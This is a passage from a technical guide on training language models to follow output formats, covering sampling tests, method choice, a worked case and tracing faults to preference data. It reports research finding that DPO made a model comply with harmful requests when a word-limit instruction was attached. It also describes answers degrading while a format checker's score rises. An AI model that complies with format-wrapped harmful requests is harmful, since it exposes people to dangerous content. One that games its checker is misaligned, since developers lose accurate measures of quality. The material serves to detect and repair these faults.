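Writing two chickpea recipes takes little reasoning, so the developer can restrict the whole output to the required format. If an invoice requires calculating totals, the model should do the arithmetic before writing the formatted output.

### One sample and many

Constrained decoding won't fix some failures, such as broken word limits, and some hosts don't offer it. Before training, the developer should check whether the model already produces correct answers at least occasionally. They can sample perhaps 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts, using the application's settings, and record the average pass rate of a single answer and the share of prompts with at least one passing answer.

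Peng and colleagues compared 64-sample and single-sample scores on IFEval before running reinforcement learning with their combination of code and a judge model. The 64-sample score was more than 20 points higher for both models tested. Training then closed much of this gap, raising the single-sample score of the Tülu 3 SFT model by 16.1 points and that of a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 15.7 points (from 59.9% to 75.6%).

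The 64-sample score can also make a model look better than it is. A prompt with one passing answer in 64 counts as solved, but at that rate a GRPO group of eight answers would contain a pass only 12% of the time. The pass rate for each prompt is therefore more informative than the overall score. Prompts with no passing answers are worth inspecting by hand, because their requirements may contradict each other or the checker may be wrong.

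### Choosing a method

| What the samples show | Method to try |
|---|---|
| Passing answers are rare even among 64 | SFT on a stronger model's answers, after checking them |
| Passing answers are common, but there are few prompts | Rejection sampling with the checker |
| No program can judge the requirement, but people or a judge model can compare answers | DPO |
| Passing answers are common, prompts are plentiful and a program can judge | Checker-based RL |

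The first row has the strongest support. A model can't learn from its own successful outputs if it never produces any, and Apple's 3B model gained more from imitating stronger models than from reinforcement learning. A short SFT stage may be enough before switching to one of the other methods.

The choice in the second row depends mostly on cost and convenience. With a hundred prompts, rejection sampling is a small job that reuses the samples from the test. But Chaudhry's GRPO run beat rejection sampling by 8 to 11 points with only a hundred prompts, so a developer who falls short of the target shouldn't assume that too few prompts are the cause. Writing more prompts for a format usually takes little work anyway.

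The DPO row covers requirements such as "lay the report out so that a busy manager can follow it". DPO also works with a checker, and a single run on pairs from the same samples is a sensible trial before committing to reinforcement learning. If the trial reaches the target, the developer can skip reinforcement learning.

The table leaves out RLHF with a reward model trained on general preferences because such models barely lower the score of a response that breaks a single requirement. There is therefore little reason to spend compute on PPO to fix a format.

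### A worked case

The numbers in this case are invented. A company uses an 8B open-weight model to produce recipes in the chickpea format, with an extra field for a summary of 20 to 30 words. Each run of the application makes twenty calls in a row, with time for one retry per call. For 95% of runs to succeed, no more than 0.26% of calls can fail, which is 5 in a test of 2,000.

The first test produces 400 failures. The team attributes 120 to the chat template and 60 to truncation. Of the rest, 70 have extra prose, 40 have broken syntax, 50 break the schema and 60 have a summary of the wrong length.

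| After this step | Failures in 2,000 |
|---|---|
| First test | 400 |
| Correcting the template and the length limit | 250 |
| Adding constrained decoding | 90 |
| Correcting the checker | 70 |
| Checker-based RL | 12 |
| Allowing one retry | 4 |

Correcting the template and the limit removes 180 failures, but 30 of the repaired replies then fail for another reason. Constrained decoding eliminates all the prose, syntax and schema errors. It can't enforce a word count, so 90 replies still have summaries of the wrong length, including 30 that previously failed for a different reason.

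The team then samples 64 answers to each of 400 other prompts. Every answer passes on 340 prompts, some pass on 56, and none pass on 4. All four are requests for recipes in Thai, which is written without spaces between words, so the checker had counted each summary as one or two words long. Those prompts pass with a better word counter, and the failures in the main test drop to 70, or 3.5%.

Retries alone won't be enough. The 56 unreliable prompts make up 14% of the sample and pass 75% of the time on average. If each passed exactly 75% of the time, both attempts would fail on 0.14 × 0.25², or 0.9%, of calls, and 84% of twenty-call runs would succeed. Some prompts are surely harder than others, so the actual success rate is lower.

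So the team has to train the model. Every prompt now has a passing answer among its 64, so the team doesn't need a stronger model's answers. A program can check the word count, and about 2,800 of the company's 20,000 logged requests should be unreliable in the same way. These conditions favor checker-based RL. The team trains on those prompts and gives no reward to a summary that a judge model finds empty or irrelevant, whatever its word count. It keeps constrained decoding on while sampling and blocks the same tokens when it computes probabilities for the update. Otherwise the update would use the wrong probabilities for the sampled tokens.

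After training, 12 calls in 2,000 fail, and 4 of those fail again on the retry. At that rate 96% of runs would succeed.

### Testing new schemas and deciding when to stop

Four failures in 2,000 is under the limit of 5, but it is also consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%. At 0.5%, only 90% of runs would succeed. If the true rate is 0.2%, the team would need more than 20,000 test prompts to show convincingly that it is below 0.26%. Short outputs and an automatic checker make a test that large affordable. A team that can't run one could count failures in live use instead.

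The model should also be tested on schemas that were absent from training, unless the application will only ever use one schema. A good test changes the field names, nesting depth and limits separately, so that a drop in the pass rate can be traced to one of them. Peng and colleagues' training data covered five types of constraint, all in single-turn English requests, but the model also improved on most other types in IFEval and on conversations in several languages. In the cheap replication of Liquid AI's experiment, however, gains in JSON barely carried over to YAML.

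General quality needs its own tests, because a format checker will pass an empty recipe if the format is correct. In Peng and colleagues' runs, training on constraints did little damage to other abilities. The Tülu model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from 78.8% to 83.4%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell from 36.4% to 36.0%. Their reward included a judge for style and content. When the reward comes from a checker alone, average answer length is a good early warning of declining quality, as it fell by three quarters in one of the IFTrain runs.

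It is time to stop training when the failure rate meets the target with some margin, when successive checkpoints differ by less than the sampling error, or when answers get worse while the checker's score keeps rising. In the last case, an earlier checkpoint is usually the one to keep.

### Tracing a fault to preference data

Sometimes the tests reveal a fault that training introduced. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after each stage shows which stage caused it. The next step is to find the training examples the model learned it from.

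Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 7B, whose preference data are public. Its *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that the model became much more willing to carry out certain harmful requests after DPO, but only if the request included an instruction about how to write the answer, such as "no more than 50 words". Without the instruction, the model still refused. Developers who train a model to follow formats should therefore include harmful requests with format instructions in their safety tests.

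The method has four steps:

1. Collect prompts on which the SFT and DPO models behave differently. Run both answers through the SFT model, and average its activations (the numbers inside the network) over each answer.
2. Subtract the SFT answer's average from the DPO answer's, then average these differences over all the prompts. The result is a direction that represents the fault.
3. Do the same subtraction for every preference pair, taking the rejected answer from the chosen one.
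4. Rank the pairs by how closely their direction matches that of the fault.

In most of the top pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful answers by 63% without lowering the IFEval score. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Twenty models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out the four worst models reduced harmful answers by 84%. Ranking the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 for a language-model judge that did the job less well.

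Goodfire later used this approach in reverse, to predict faults before training. In September 2026, Ai2 (the Allen Institute) described how Goodfire had applied it to Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3. DPO on Dolci improved general ability but made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, especially those presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this increase in compliance to individual preference pairs. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that predictions from about 260,000 pairs explained 90% of the variation in what the model learned (R² = 0.9). The faults were harder to repair than to predict; for example, Goodfire could only partly correct a tendency to invent web links.

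*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) compares four repairs. A developer can remove the data that teaches an unwanted trait, subtract a penalty for the trait from the reward, or shift the model's activations towards the trait during training so that the model doesn't have to learn it. The fourth repair, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction asking for the trait to the training prompt. If many chosen answers open with a greeting, the prompt says "open with a greeting". Training can then tie the greeting to the instruction, so the model should greet less often once the instruction is removed. This is the reverse of the rejection-sampling technique of deleting a helpful system prompt before training, which makes the model learn the behaviour unprompted.

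A format fault is usually easier to trace than a harmful one because a program can find it in the text. If a model starts adding "Sure!" after DPO, the developer can count how many chosen and rejected answers open that way. If 30% of the chosen answers do but only 10% of the rejected ones, training on these pairs encourages the greeting, and the developer can tell this without a probe. The developer can then delete the greetings from the chosen answers, rerun DPO from the SFT checkpoint and repeat the tests.
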